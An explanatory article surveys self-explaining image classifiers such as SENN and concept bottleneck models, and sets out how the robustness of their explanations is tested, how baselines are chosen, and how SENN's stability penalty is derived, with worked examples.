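# Self-explaining neural networks as baselines for explanation robustness: concept bottleneck and attribution-based models

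## Self-explaining networks and what it means for an explanation to be robust

A self-explaining neural network computes its prediction from an explanation and outputs both. The explanation is something a person can read, such as a list of attributes or a comparison with stored examples. An ordinary image classifier instead turns pixels into a class label through many layers of numbers with no assigned meaning, and its output doesn't show how it reached the label.

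Researchers often test new interpretable architectures against two earlier designs. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed SENN, a model that multiplies concept scores by relevance scores and adds up the products. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that first predict human-annotated attributes and then predict the class from those attributes alone. One property researchers test is robustness, meaning whether the explanation stays roughly the same when the input changes by an amount too small to matter.

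### Explaining afterwards and explaining by construction

Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a network after it has been trained. Saliency methods use gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel affects the class score. The widely used LIME and SHAP run the network on altered copies of the input and infer from the results how much each feature contributed to the prediction. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) adopts Cynthia Rudin's distinction between explaining models post hoc and designing models that people can understand without a separate explanation method.

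In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a network self-interpretable, their word for self-explaining, only if it meets two requirements. It must produce its explanation at the same time as its prediction, and it must be differentiable from end to end, so that ordinary gradient training can train the whole network. A decision tree is easy to read but fails the second requirement.

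A saliency map may be inaccurate even when the network works well, because the map and the prediction come from separate calculations. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the class only from its concept scores, so a wrong score is an error inside the classifier, even if the predicted label is correct.

### One bird, three explanations

Suppose the input is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, and three different networks all classify it correctly.

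A CBM scores every attribute on a fixed list, and a final stage predicts the species from those scores. The scores are the explanation, which might read (with invented figures) "striped back 0.94, brown wings 0.88, red belly 0.02", and so on. Koh and colleagues emphasise that a user can edit the scores, for instance by setting "red belly" to 1, and see how this affects the predicted species.

SENN assigns each concept score a relevance that depends on the image. If "striped back" has a score of 0.94 and a relevance of +1.5, it contributes +1.41 to the sparrow's total. The same stripes might count for less in another photograph. SENN can learn its concepts from the data, but learned concepts have no names, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display each one through the few training images that activate it most strongly. The user has to work out what those images share.

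A prototype network explains its classification of an image by showing which learned examples the image resembles. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It learns a set of prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training photograph. For a new image, it compares every prototype with every location and keeps each prototype's best match. It then computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores for each class, a step that *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a clay-coloured sparrow, which the network identifies because its head and wing bars resemble stored prototypes of those parts.

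Ji and colleagues sort self-explaining networks into five families by the form of the explanation. CBMs are concept-based and ProtoPNet is prototype-based. Function-based networks use readable mathematical functions as components, and rule-based networks incorporate logical rules. The survey puts SENN in the attribution-based family, as a pioneer among models whose coefficients vary with the input.

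That last placement is debatable. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) groups SENN with CBMs as a concept-based model, and either label fits because a SENN explanation contains both concept scores and relevance scores. Anyone measuring how much a SENN's explanation changes must therefore decide which part to measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the explanation as both parts, but their stability test measures only the relevance scores.

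### Four recurring datasets

- **MNIST** consists of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. It has no concept annotations, so SENN has to learn its concepts there.
- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked 312 binary attributes, which Koh and colleagues reduced to 112 concepts.
- **OAI** (the Osteoarthritis Initiative) supplies knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations, each with ten clinical concepts and a four-level severity grade that radiologists assessed.
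- **RIVAL-10** contains about 26,000 photographs from the large ImageNet collection, with labels for 18 attributes on each image, according to *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). Its ten classes match those of CIFAR-10, a common small-image benchmark. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) adds that every attribute present in an image comes with a mask marking where it is.

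The meaning of a concept label varies between the datasets. The CUB crowdworkers were not bird experts and often disagreed, one marking a belly as red and another as rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote per species, so if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, whatever its photograph shows. In OAI and RIVAL-10, the labels describe individual images. Two knees of the same grade can therefore correctly have different findings, which makes a false finding harder to spot in OAI than in CUB.

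### Perturbations, budgets and the search for the worst case

A perturbation is a small change added to the input. A test caps its size with a budget, written ε. Many tests measure size by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single input value. If a perturbation shifts three pixels by 2, −8 and 5, its ℓ∞ norm is 8. (Its Euclidean length is √93, or about 9.6.) An ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets every pixel in the image change by up to 8. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, chose this norm because it tightly controls how much an individual feature can change.

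Budgets are comparable only on the same pixel scale. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale that Sinha and colleagues use.

The simplest test adds random noise within the budget. A worst-case test looks for the most damaging perturbation the budget allows, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an explanation it runs like this:

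1. Start at the original image, or very close to it, and record the explanation and the predicted class.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would push the new explanation further from the recorded one. The gradient of a dissimilarity measure gives the answer for all pixels at once.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If any pixel is now further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
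5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Among the images that keep the original class, return the one whose explanation has changed most.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran an attack of this form for 300 iterations with a step size of 0.5. To attack the prediction instead of the explanation, a tester replaces the dissimilarity measure with the classification error and drops the requirement that the predicted class stay the same.

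PGD can show that an explanation is fragile, but it cannot prove one robust, because the search may stall. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so the gradient that step 2 needs for a gradient-based explanation is zero. The search then has no direction to follow, and a tester would record near-perfect robustness even if the explanation were fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function during the search, and the images they found still worked against the original network.

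### Which change counts

A small perturbation to the input may change the predicted class, the explanation, or both. Prediction robustness measures how rarely the class changes, and explanation robustness measures how little the explanation changes when the class stays the same.

In a CBM or a SENN, the class is a function of the explanation, so a changed class always implies some change in the underlying scores. But many different lists of concept scores lead to the same species or grade, so a search can change the scores without changing the class.

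When the prediction and the explanation both change, the new explanation may accurately describe the new prediction, in which case the problem is with the prediction. Tests of explanation robustness therefore hold the predicted class fixed. Predictions and explanations can also be fragile in different ways. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions in which the explanation and the prediction change fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two as orthogonal. Training a network to keep its predictions stable therefore does not necessarily make its explanations stable.

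Sinha and colleagues illustrate the danger with a knee X-ray. Their perturbation leaves the severity grade unchanged but greatly raises the score for "osteophytes femur lateral", bone spurs on the outer side of the thighbone. A clinician who checks the grade finds it correct and so has, if anything, more reason to believe the bone spur finding. They suggest that the patient could then be given expensive medication or even surgery for a problem they do not have. The scenario is hypothetical, but a test of accuracy would not detect the false finding, because the grade is still correct.

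In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) raise a similar worry about credit decisions. A user could manipulate an input so that a lender's decision appears to rest on features the lender is not allowed to use.

But an explanation can change sharply between similar inputs and still be correct. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at its root on a single feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use quite different features, so their correct explanations must differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to trace every influence, including background noise, while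 someone trying to understand what is being modelled needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so.

An outside procedure can smooth a post hoc explanation without changing the network. A self-explaining network leaves less room for this because its explanation is part of how it makes predictions. If the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) were smoothed only for display, they would no longer be the scores the model uses to predict, so a stable explanation has to come from the network itself.

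### Post hoc fragility and the hope for built-in explanations

The early evidence of fragility concerned post hoc methods. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and explained them with three attribution methods. After random shifts of 8 per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Directed searches changed the explanations far more. Explanations that point to influential training examples were also fragile. With pixel changes of the same size, only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five.

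They attributed the differences between explanations to the network rather than to the explanation methods. A saliency map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, but that sensitivity differs between two nearly identical images. Dombrowski and colleagues later explained this geometrically. A gradient changes direction quickly where the network's output curves sharply, so limiting the curvature also limits how much a gradient explanation can change. On CIFAR-10, they found that low levels of noise reduced accuracy comparatively little but sharply reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations.

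The robustness paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola extended the finding to LIME and SHAP. Both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. In the paper's most striking example, a perturbed photograph of a bull mastiff looks the same as the original and gets the same class with almost the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), yet its saliency map is very different. This example is a single picture because the search took too much computation to repeat across a dataset of large images. On 100 MNIST test images, small perturbations significantly affected every method they tried, LIME most of all.

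Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also proposed SENN to address unstable explanations. If explanations change sharply between similar inputs because the network is so far from linear, one can train a network to behave almost linearly around each input, and SENN's training includes a penalty that encourages this. In their tests on small benchmark datasets, SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the post hoc methods. The expectation that self-interpretable networks give more robust explanations spread well beyond SENN. Ji and colleagues still cite the doubtful robustness of post hoc explanations as a reason for the growing interest in such networks.

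Building the explanation into the network ensures that the prediction depends on it, but does not by itself make the explanation stable. Without the penalty, SENN produced highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of one input. The training objective of a standard CBM has one error term for the concepts and another for the class, and neither compares neighbouring inputs. Sinha and colleagues observed in 2022 that existing defences for feature-level explanations covered only post hoc methods, and that they could not apply these defences directly to a network with built-in concepts.

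## Choosing which interpretable models to compare against

A robustness score for a new network is hard to interpret without scores for other models on the same test. If 80% of an explanation stays the same after a perturbation, that is good if similar models score 50% and poor if they score 95%. Researchers call the existing models used for this comparison baselines.

### Why SENN and the CBM became standard

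SENN and the CBM both have a simple form. A CBM computes f(g(x)), where g is the concept stage and f is the class stage. SENN computes θ(x)ᵀh(x), where θ(x) gives the relevance scores and h(x) the concept scores. According to *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), the main difference between them is that SENN trains without concept labels. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) chose both models in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* because together they cover learning with and without concept labels, and call them the basic methods for supervised and unsupervised concept learning, with the CBM as the supervised one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed SENN, with introducing the idea of a self-explaining network.

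Available code is another reason to choose a model. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) used "well tested publicly available code" for SENN and its variant DiSENN. It also used public code for BotCL, a model from *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) that learns concepts without labels.

SENN's code is also easy to change, and three papers have used different networks under that name, so their scores are not comparable. The 2024 paper put a 34-layer image network (ResNet34) inside SENN, while Sarkar and colleagues used the 18-layer version. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) used SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. Their 13 inputs were already readable quantities such as signal strength, so they removed the concept-learning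 stage and treated the inputs as concepts.

A third reason is that a tester can read off the explanation and score it. A tester can check the CBM's concept scores against the annotations, but SENN's learned concepts have no annotations. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested SENN alongside their own model, LCBM, which also learns its concepts. To judge the concepts, they paired each annotated concept with the learned concept that fitted it best. They also asked 72 people 18 questions each, such as what concept a set of images had in common.

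The CBM's advantage depends on datasets with concept labels. Sarkar and colleagues could use the CBM on CUB and AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 attributes. Their results table has "NA" in the CBM column for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have no concept labels.

Papers often include SENN for reasons other than testing robustness, even though its explicit stability claim should make it the natural baseline for such tests. De Santis and colleagues measured accuracy, concept quality and the effect of switching concept scores at random, without perturbing any images. Nowosadko and colleagues varied the weight of SENN's stability penalty and reported a trade-off between stability and reward, but they compared SENN with an ordinary network only on reward.

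### What recent papers compare with

*Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the widest set of baselines. It proposes AGAIN, which uses logical rules to correct a CBM's concept scores, and compares it with eight concept-level models and six models that incorporate outside knowledge. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces SITE, an image classifier trained so that its heatmap rotates and shifts with the image. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies neural probabilistic circuits (NPCs), which pass predicted attributes to a probabilistic model of attributes and classes, and proposes a more robust version called RNPC.

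Two other recent papers propose CBM variants. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests its variant, HypCBM, on CIFAR-100 images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) turns ordinary classifiers into CBMs without using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

| New model | Baselines | What the comparison measures | Robustness |
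|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN (Li and colleagues) | Concept-level: CBM, Hard AR, ICBM, PCBM, ProbCBM, Label-free CBM, ProtoCBM, ECBMs. Knowledge-based: DeepProblog, MBM, C-HMCNN, LEN, DKAA, MORDAA | Concept accuracy and agreement with logical rules on perturbed images | Explanation |
| SITE, heatmaps (Wang and Wang) | Six post hoc methods, including Grad-CAM and plain gradients | Consistency when the image rotates or shifts | Explanation |
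| SITE, accuracy (Wang and Wang) | Decision tree, random forest, logistic regression, XGBoost, NAM, ordinary networks | Class accuracy | None |
| RNPC (Chen and Zhao) | NPC, CBM, DCR | Class accuracy under attack | Prediction |
| LCBM (De Santis and colleagues) | SENN, two versions of BotCL, ProtoPNet, Label-free CBM, ordinary network | Accuracy, concept quality, user study | None |
| HypCBM (*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*) | A baseline with a matched number of active concepts | Overlap of active concepts, and accuracy, on corrupted images | Both |
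| U-F²-CBM (*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*) | Label-free CBM, LaBo, CDM, DCLIP, DN-CBM, DCBM | ImageNet accuracy | None |

The AGAIN and RNPC papers, the two that attack the input, both use the CBM as a baseline, and neither includes SENN. In this table, SENN appears only in the LCBM row, which reports results on unperturbed images.

The measures differ as much as the baselines do. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* states that, as far as its authors knew, no earlier work had standardised a measure of explanation stability for CBMs, and it proposes one. Chen and Zhao score only the predicted class. RNPC is designed to find the right class even when some of the predicted attributes are wrong, so it can score high in their test even if its explanation is badly damaged.

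### Four choices, in order

The first criterion for choosing a baseline is its unit of explanation, because scores for different units are not comparable. An explanation may score pixels, learned concepts, or annotated concepts. Wang and Wang point out that SENN and CBMs explain through higher-level features, whereas the Neural Additive Model (NAM) gives the same kind of explanation as SITE. NAM is therefore a suitable baseline for SITE's heatmaps, but Wang and Wang compared the two models only on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, NAM reached 37.0% and SITE 89.2%.

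Suppose a paper compares a new concept model only with a pixel-attribution method. It scores each by overlap, which is the number of items in both the old and the new explanation divided by the number in either.

- The concept model marks 20 attributes of a bird as present. After the perturbation it drops one correct attribute and adds a false one, so 19 of 21 attributes overlap.
- The pixel method highlights a square of 32 by 32 pixels over the bird's head. After the perturbation the square sits four pixels further right, so 896 of 1,152 pixels overlap.

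| Model | Unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| New concept model | Annotated concept | 0.90 |
| Pixel-attribution method | Pixel | 0.78 |
| Standard CBM | Annotated concept | Not tested |

The concept model appears more robust, although its explanation now includes a false attribute while the heatmap still highlights the head. The missing CBM score matters more than the gap between the other two scores, because if a standard CBM also scored 0.90, the new architecture would have added nothing to robustness.

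The choice also depends on whether the dataset has concept labels. A standard CBM needs them, so without labels the candidates are models such as SENN and BotCL, or a Label-free CBM. For the Label-free CBM, De Santis and colleagues had a language model propose the concepts when the dataset did not define any. Some variants are unusable even when labels exist. Li and colleagues could run only four of their eight concept-level baselines on a synthetic dataset whose concepts are handwritten digits, because the others could not capture those concepts automatically.

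Where concept labels exist, every model in a comparison should have the same access to them. Sarkar and colleagues' model reached 65.28% accuracy on CUB when trained with the labels and 63.05% without them. SENN, which had no labels, reached 58.81%, and the CBM, which had them, reached 64.17%. The labelled version of Sarkar and colleagues' model therefore leads SENN by 6.5 points, but about a third of that lead comes from the labels. Its lead over the CBM is only 1.1 points.

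An ordinary classifier belongs in any comparison that reports accuracy, because it shows how much performance is lost by making the model interpretable. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a simple ResNet-50 classifier trained only on ImageNet outperformed a CBM on that dataset, even though the CBM was built on a CLIP model trained on 400 million samples. The loss can also be close to zero. In the mobile network experiment, SENN's mean reward was 1.805 and the ordinary network's was 1.803, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

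Another reason to compare Sarkar and colleagues' accuracy figures with an ordinary classifier's is that their model predicts the class from the underlying image network without going through the concepts. A term in the training objective encourages a second, concept-based prediction to agree with the first. SENN and the CBM have to predict through their concepts, so a plain ResNet-18 is a closer comparison for the accuracy of Sarkar and colleagues' model than either of them.

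A post hoc method is needed to test whether built-in explanations are more stable than added ones, but it contributes little to a comparison between two concept models. The result also depends on which post hoc method the tester picks and which network it explains. Wang and Wang scored heatmap consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they applied six post hoc methods to SITE itself, the scores ranged from 0.12 for excitation backpropagation to 0.88 for Grad-CAM. SITE's own heatmaps scored higher than all six, but reporting only the weakest method would have made the lead look much larger. Linear approximation scored 0.85 when it explained SITE and 0.42 when it explained an ordinary ResNet-18. Wang and Wang report both results, and the one for the ordinary network is the right comparison if the question is what a user gains by replacing that network.

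The last choice is a baseline trained for robustness. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a new architecture is better than ordinary adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs). Li and colleagues retrained all eight concept-level baselines this way. On CUB, at their largest perturbation budget, retraining raised the standard CBM's score for agreement with logical rules from 39.4 to 59.6 out of 100, which reduced AGAIN's lead over it from 52 points to 32. The retraining helped only against the kind of perturbation used in it. Against other kinds, the CBM's score barely changed, from 39.4 to 39.7.

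Both sides of the comparison should have the option of adversarial training. Chen and Zhao's comparison on traffic signs includes adversarially trained versions of NPC and RNPC but not of the CBM or DCR, so some of those versions' lead may come from the training. For SENN, the equivalent is its stability penalty. A SENN trained with the penalty close to zero is not a fair test of the stability claim, so a paper that uses SENN as a baseline should report the penalty's weight.

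### The case against habit

A model can become a common baseline because it came early and is easy to describe, even if it performs poorly. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* reports lower accuracy for SENN than for ProtoPNet, another model from 2018, on three of four datasets, with a gap of about eight points on two of them. SENN also had the lowest accuracy on all four datasets in Sarkar and colleagues' table. Beating SENN on accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a new design is good. SENN also uses more resources than Sarkar and colleagues' model, which needs only about 60% of its storage and training time.

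Even when a paper tests several baselines, the size of the improvement can depend heavily on which one is quoted. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, with 30 concepts, De Santis and colleagues report that their model improves accuracy by up to 50% over the worst baseline and up to 17% over the runner-up. The comparison with the runner-up is the relevant one for deciding whether to use the new model.

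Results on clean data are a poor guide to which baseline is robust. On unperturbed CUB images, the standard CBM scores 96.3 on Li and colleagues' measure of rule agreement, and ECBMs, a 2024 variant, score 96.4. At the largest perturbation budget, the CBM falls to 39.4 and ECBMs to 64.7, both without adversarial training. A paper that compared its method only with the standard CBM would overstate its gain at that budget by about 25 points.

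Older models are still useful baselines because they help to explain where a gain comes from. A standard CBM has few parts, so a difference between it and a variant is easier to trace to the part that changed. SENN serves the same purpose for models that learn their concepts, and BotCL, which De Santis and colleagues describe as an enhancement of SENN, is a natural stronger baseline to use alongside it. A comparison with the strongest recent model that has the same unit of explanation and the same access to labels shows whether there is a gain at all.

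## Building an attribution-based baseline: the self-explaining neural network

SENN keeps the form of a linear regression but uses neural networks to compute the coefficients and, where needed, the features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive it by generalizing linear regression in steps. Each step makes the model more powerful but harder to interpret, and most of the design work goes into keeping it interpretable.

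### From linear regression to SENN

A linear regression predicts

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀.

This model is interpretable because its features are measured quantities and each coefficient shows how strongly its feature raises or lowers the prediction. The model also combines the products θᵢxᵢ only by adding them, so the effect of each feature stays separate.

A self-explaining neural network lets the coefficients of a linear regression depend on the input. Without the constant term, the model is f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes θ(x). This form alone does not make the model interpretable, because any function f can be written this way for nonzero x by setting θ(x) = f(x)·x/‖x‖². The coefficients can be interpreted only if they stay nearly constant around each input, so that the model behaves like an ordinary linear regression there.

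The next change replaces raw features with concepts, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). A stroke or a texture may mean more to a person than a single pixel does. The concept function h can add up groups of inputs, apply expert-designed filters, measure the distance to stored examples, or be a neural network. Setting h(x) = x brings back the raw features.

A general aggregator g can replace the sum if it ignores the order of the concepts, keeps their effects separate, and preserves the sign and relative size of each contribution. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a plain sum in all their experiments. For classification, θ(x) holds one relevance score per concept and class, and the explanation shows the scores for the predicted class.

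Their definition of a self-explaining model has five conditions:

1. The aggregator is monotone and combines the concepts by adding up separate effects.
2. Raising any one product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the output.
3. Near any given input, the relevance scores change at most in proportion to the concept scores.
4. A person can interpret each concept.
5. There are few concepts.

Choosing a sum satisfies conditions 1 and 2. Conditions 4 and 5 require judgement and depend on the application. Condition 3 requires that for every input x₀ there exist a distance δ and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x within a distance δ of x₀. L may vary between inputs because real data often have an irregular shape and a single bound could be too strict. The definition does not limit the size of L, so a model can satisfy it even if its relevance scores change very steeply. The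 local Lipschitz estimate, a common robustness measure, estimates L.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose a SENN has to decide whether a handwritten digit is a 7 or a 9, using three concepts that happen to have clear meanings. The figures are invented.

| Concept | Score | Relevance for 7 | Contribution to 7 | Relevance for 9 | Contribution to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
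| Bar at the top | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **2.7** | | **1.7** |

A softmax turns the totals into probabilities of 73% for 7 and 27% for 9. The network predicts a 7, mainly because of the diagonal stroke.

The number to show a user is the product of a concept's relevance and its score. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about four graduate students' reimplementation, points out that relevance scores alone are misleading because learned concept scores can be negative. A concept with a relevance of +2 and a score of −0.5 contributes −1, so it counts against the class.

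A user will probably also use the table to predict what would happen if the loop were more complete. For each unit increase in the loop score, the total for 7 would fall by 3 and the total for 9 would rise by 4, so the prediction would switch from 7 to 9 once the loop score passed about 0.24. This forecast is right only if the relevance scores stay constant as the loop score changes, which SENN's stability penalty is meant to ensure.

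### Deriving the stability penalty

If the relevance scores were constants, f would be a linear function of the concept vector z = h(x), and its derivative with respect to z would be θ. The chain rule connects that derivative to the gradient with respect to the input:

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jₕ(x).

Here Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of h, is the table of derivatives of every concept score with respect to every input value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to match ∇_z f, but this is hard to enforce directly. They therefore put θ(x) in its place and penalise the mismatch:

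L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖.

Automatic differentiation can compute every term, so the penalty fits into ordinary gradient training.

A one-input model with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x computes f(x) = x². At x = 3 the relevance score is 3, which suggests that the output rises by 3 per unit of x, but the true slope is 6. The penalty is the difference, 3, and it would be zero if θ were constant.

The product rule shows what the penalty controls. When the aggregator is a sum, ∇ₓf = θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), where J_θ is the Jacobian of the relevance scores. Subtracting the first term leaves

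L_θ = ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖.

The penalty weights the rate of change of each relevance score by its concept score, adds the results over the concepts, and takes the norm of the sum. Opposite changes can therefore cancel before the norm is taken. Suppose two concepts both keep a score of 1 while their relevance scores slide from 5 and −3 to −3 and 5. The total stays at 2, so the penalty is zero throughout, even though the explanation has reversed. This also breaks condition 3, since the relevance scores changed while the concept scores didn't. A low penalty is therefore evidence that the explanation is stable, but doesn't prove it.

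A concept with a score near zero contributes little to the penalty, so its relevance can vary almost freely. The penalty also doesn't stop the concept scores from changing. A perturbation that raises a loop concept's score from 0.1 to 0.9 can leave L_θ at zero, and later attacks on SENN targeted the concepts for this or a similar reason. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post that proposes a variant of SENN, argues that the concept stage should also be stable between close inputs of the same class.

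Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, object to relying on the gradient at all, partly because a model builder cannot adjust it to a chosen neighbourhood size. This is a drawback when the test perturbs inputs by a fixed budget ε.

One way round the cancellation problem is to penalise changes in the coefficients directly. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, apply SENN to time series, using past values as the concepts. They replace the gradient penalty with the average squared difference between the coefficients at consecutive time steps. If that difference is zero, the model is linear on the training data. A time series already contains neighbouring inputs, whereas someone working with images would have to generate them.

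### The full loss

With learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train all parts of the network together on

L = L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξLₕ(x, x̂).

L_y is the classification error, λ sets the strength of the stability penalty, and ξ sets the weight of Lₕ, the reconstruction error. The concept stage is the first half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A decoder turns the concept scores back into an image x̂, and Lₕ is ‖x − x̂‖ or a similar measure, which is large if the scores have lost information. A model that uses raw features doesn't need this term because it doesn't compress the input into concepts.

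The concepts should also be sparse, with only a few active for any one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state this requirement but do not write it as a separate loss term. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* does, defining Lₕ as the reconstruction error plus a sparsity loss. The version of Lₕ in *C-SENN* (2022), which presents a contrastive variant, includes only the reconstruction error. Two groups can therefore both follow the literature and train different models, so anyone using SENN as a baseline should report which loss they minimised.

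### What the constraints cost in accuracy

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported MNIST accuracy of 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, λ = 1. This is a difference of about 41 errors on the 10,000 test images, from 89 to 130. The model they used for their example explanations scored 99.03%.

On COMPAS, a dataset of demographic features and scores for the risk of reoffending, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy and logistic regression 78.54%. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the low figures for both to inconsistent examples in the data. On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56%, which they describe as on par with regularised models of that size.

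Of these results, only the MNIST one shows how the penalty affects accuracy, because it alone compares the same network with and without the penalty. The COMPAS comparison shows that SENN improves on a simpler model, and the CIFAR-10 result has no directly comparable figure. In some of the other SENN experiments, a moderate penalty raised accuracy, probably because it also reduced overfitting.

Reproductions have been less favourable. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a reproduction by four students, uses a new implementation, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. It matched the original accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but strengthening the penalty reduced accuracy significantly more than the 2018 paper reports. The students also note that both datasets are too simple to show that SENN can match the best ordinary networks. A student project is modest evidence, and the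 students warn against concluding that the original results are invalid.

Other researchers have also criticized SENN's accuracy. Plumb and colleagues trained it on a small breast cancer dataset and concluded that its design "seriously impaired its accuracy" compared with their own method. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) say that the first self-explaining networks of this kind lacked both accuracy and general applicability. Both groups were proposing competing methods, so they had a reason to find fault with SENN, but the low accuracies that Sarkar and colleagues obtained on CUB and CIFAR-10 also suggest that accuracy is a weakness.

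### Choices for the builder

The concepts h(x) can be raw features or learned. Raw features work well when there are few of them and each has a meaning, as in COMPAS or in the mobile network experiment by Nowosadko and colleagues. On images, they lead to noisy explanations that change when the input changes invisibly. With raw features, h(x) = x, so Jₕ is the identity matrix and the penalty becomes ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)‖, which pushes the relevance scores towards the gradient during training. A raw-pixel SENN with a strong penalty therefore gives roughly the same explanation as a saliency map.

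Learned concepts avoid this, but the user has to guess their meaning from the images that activate them most, and people can guess differently. In their main MNIST example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret Concept 3 as diagonal strokes. The students describe it as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke, and remark that such explanations require some imagination. They had difficulty finding any example from their own models whose explanation made sense, and those they found were not typical.

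The display method is part of the problem. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* points out that one could also show the images that activate a concept least, and a viewer might then give the same concept a different meaning. The training objective contributes too, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the image, including details unrelated to the class. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active at once, but a single concept can still mix thickness with roundness.

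Both student posts replace the autoencoder with a variational one, which maps each image to a probability distribution over concept scores and encourages the scores to vary independently. DiSENN, from the first post, displays a concept by varying its score and decoding the results, so the user sees a digit gradually widen or tilt. Some of its concepts still overlapped. VaeSENN, from *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, first trains a separate network to capture style, such as slant, and keep it out of the concepts. With noise added to the concept scores, VaeSENN decoded visibly better digits than SENN at similar accuracy, but it showed no clear advantage in separating the concepts.

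Unnamed concepts can still be useful. On CIFAR-10, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found concepts dominated by particular colours and patterns such as stripes. Their SENN misclassified one deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". A developer can see from this what to fix, even if nobody can name the concept exactly.

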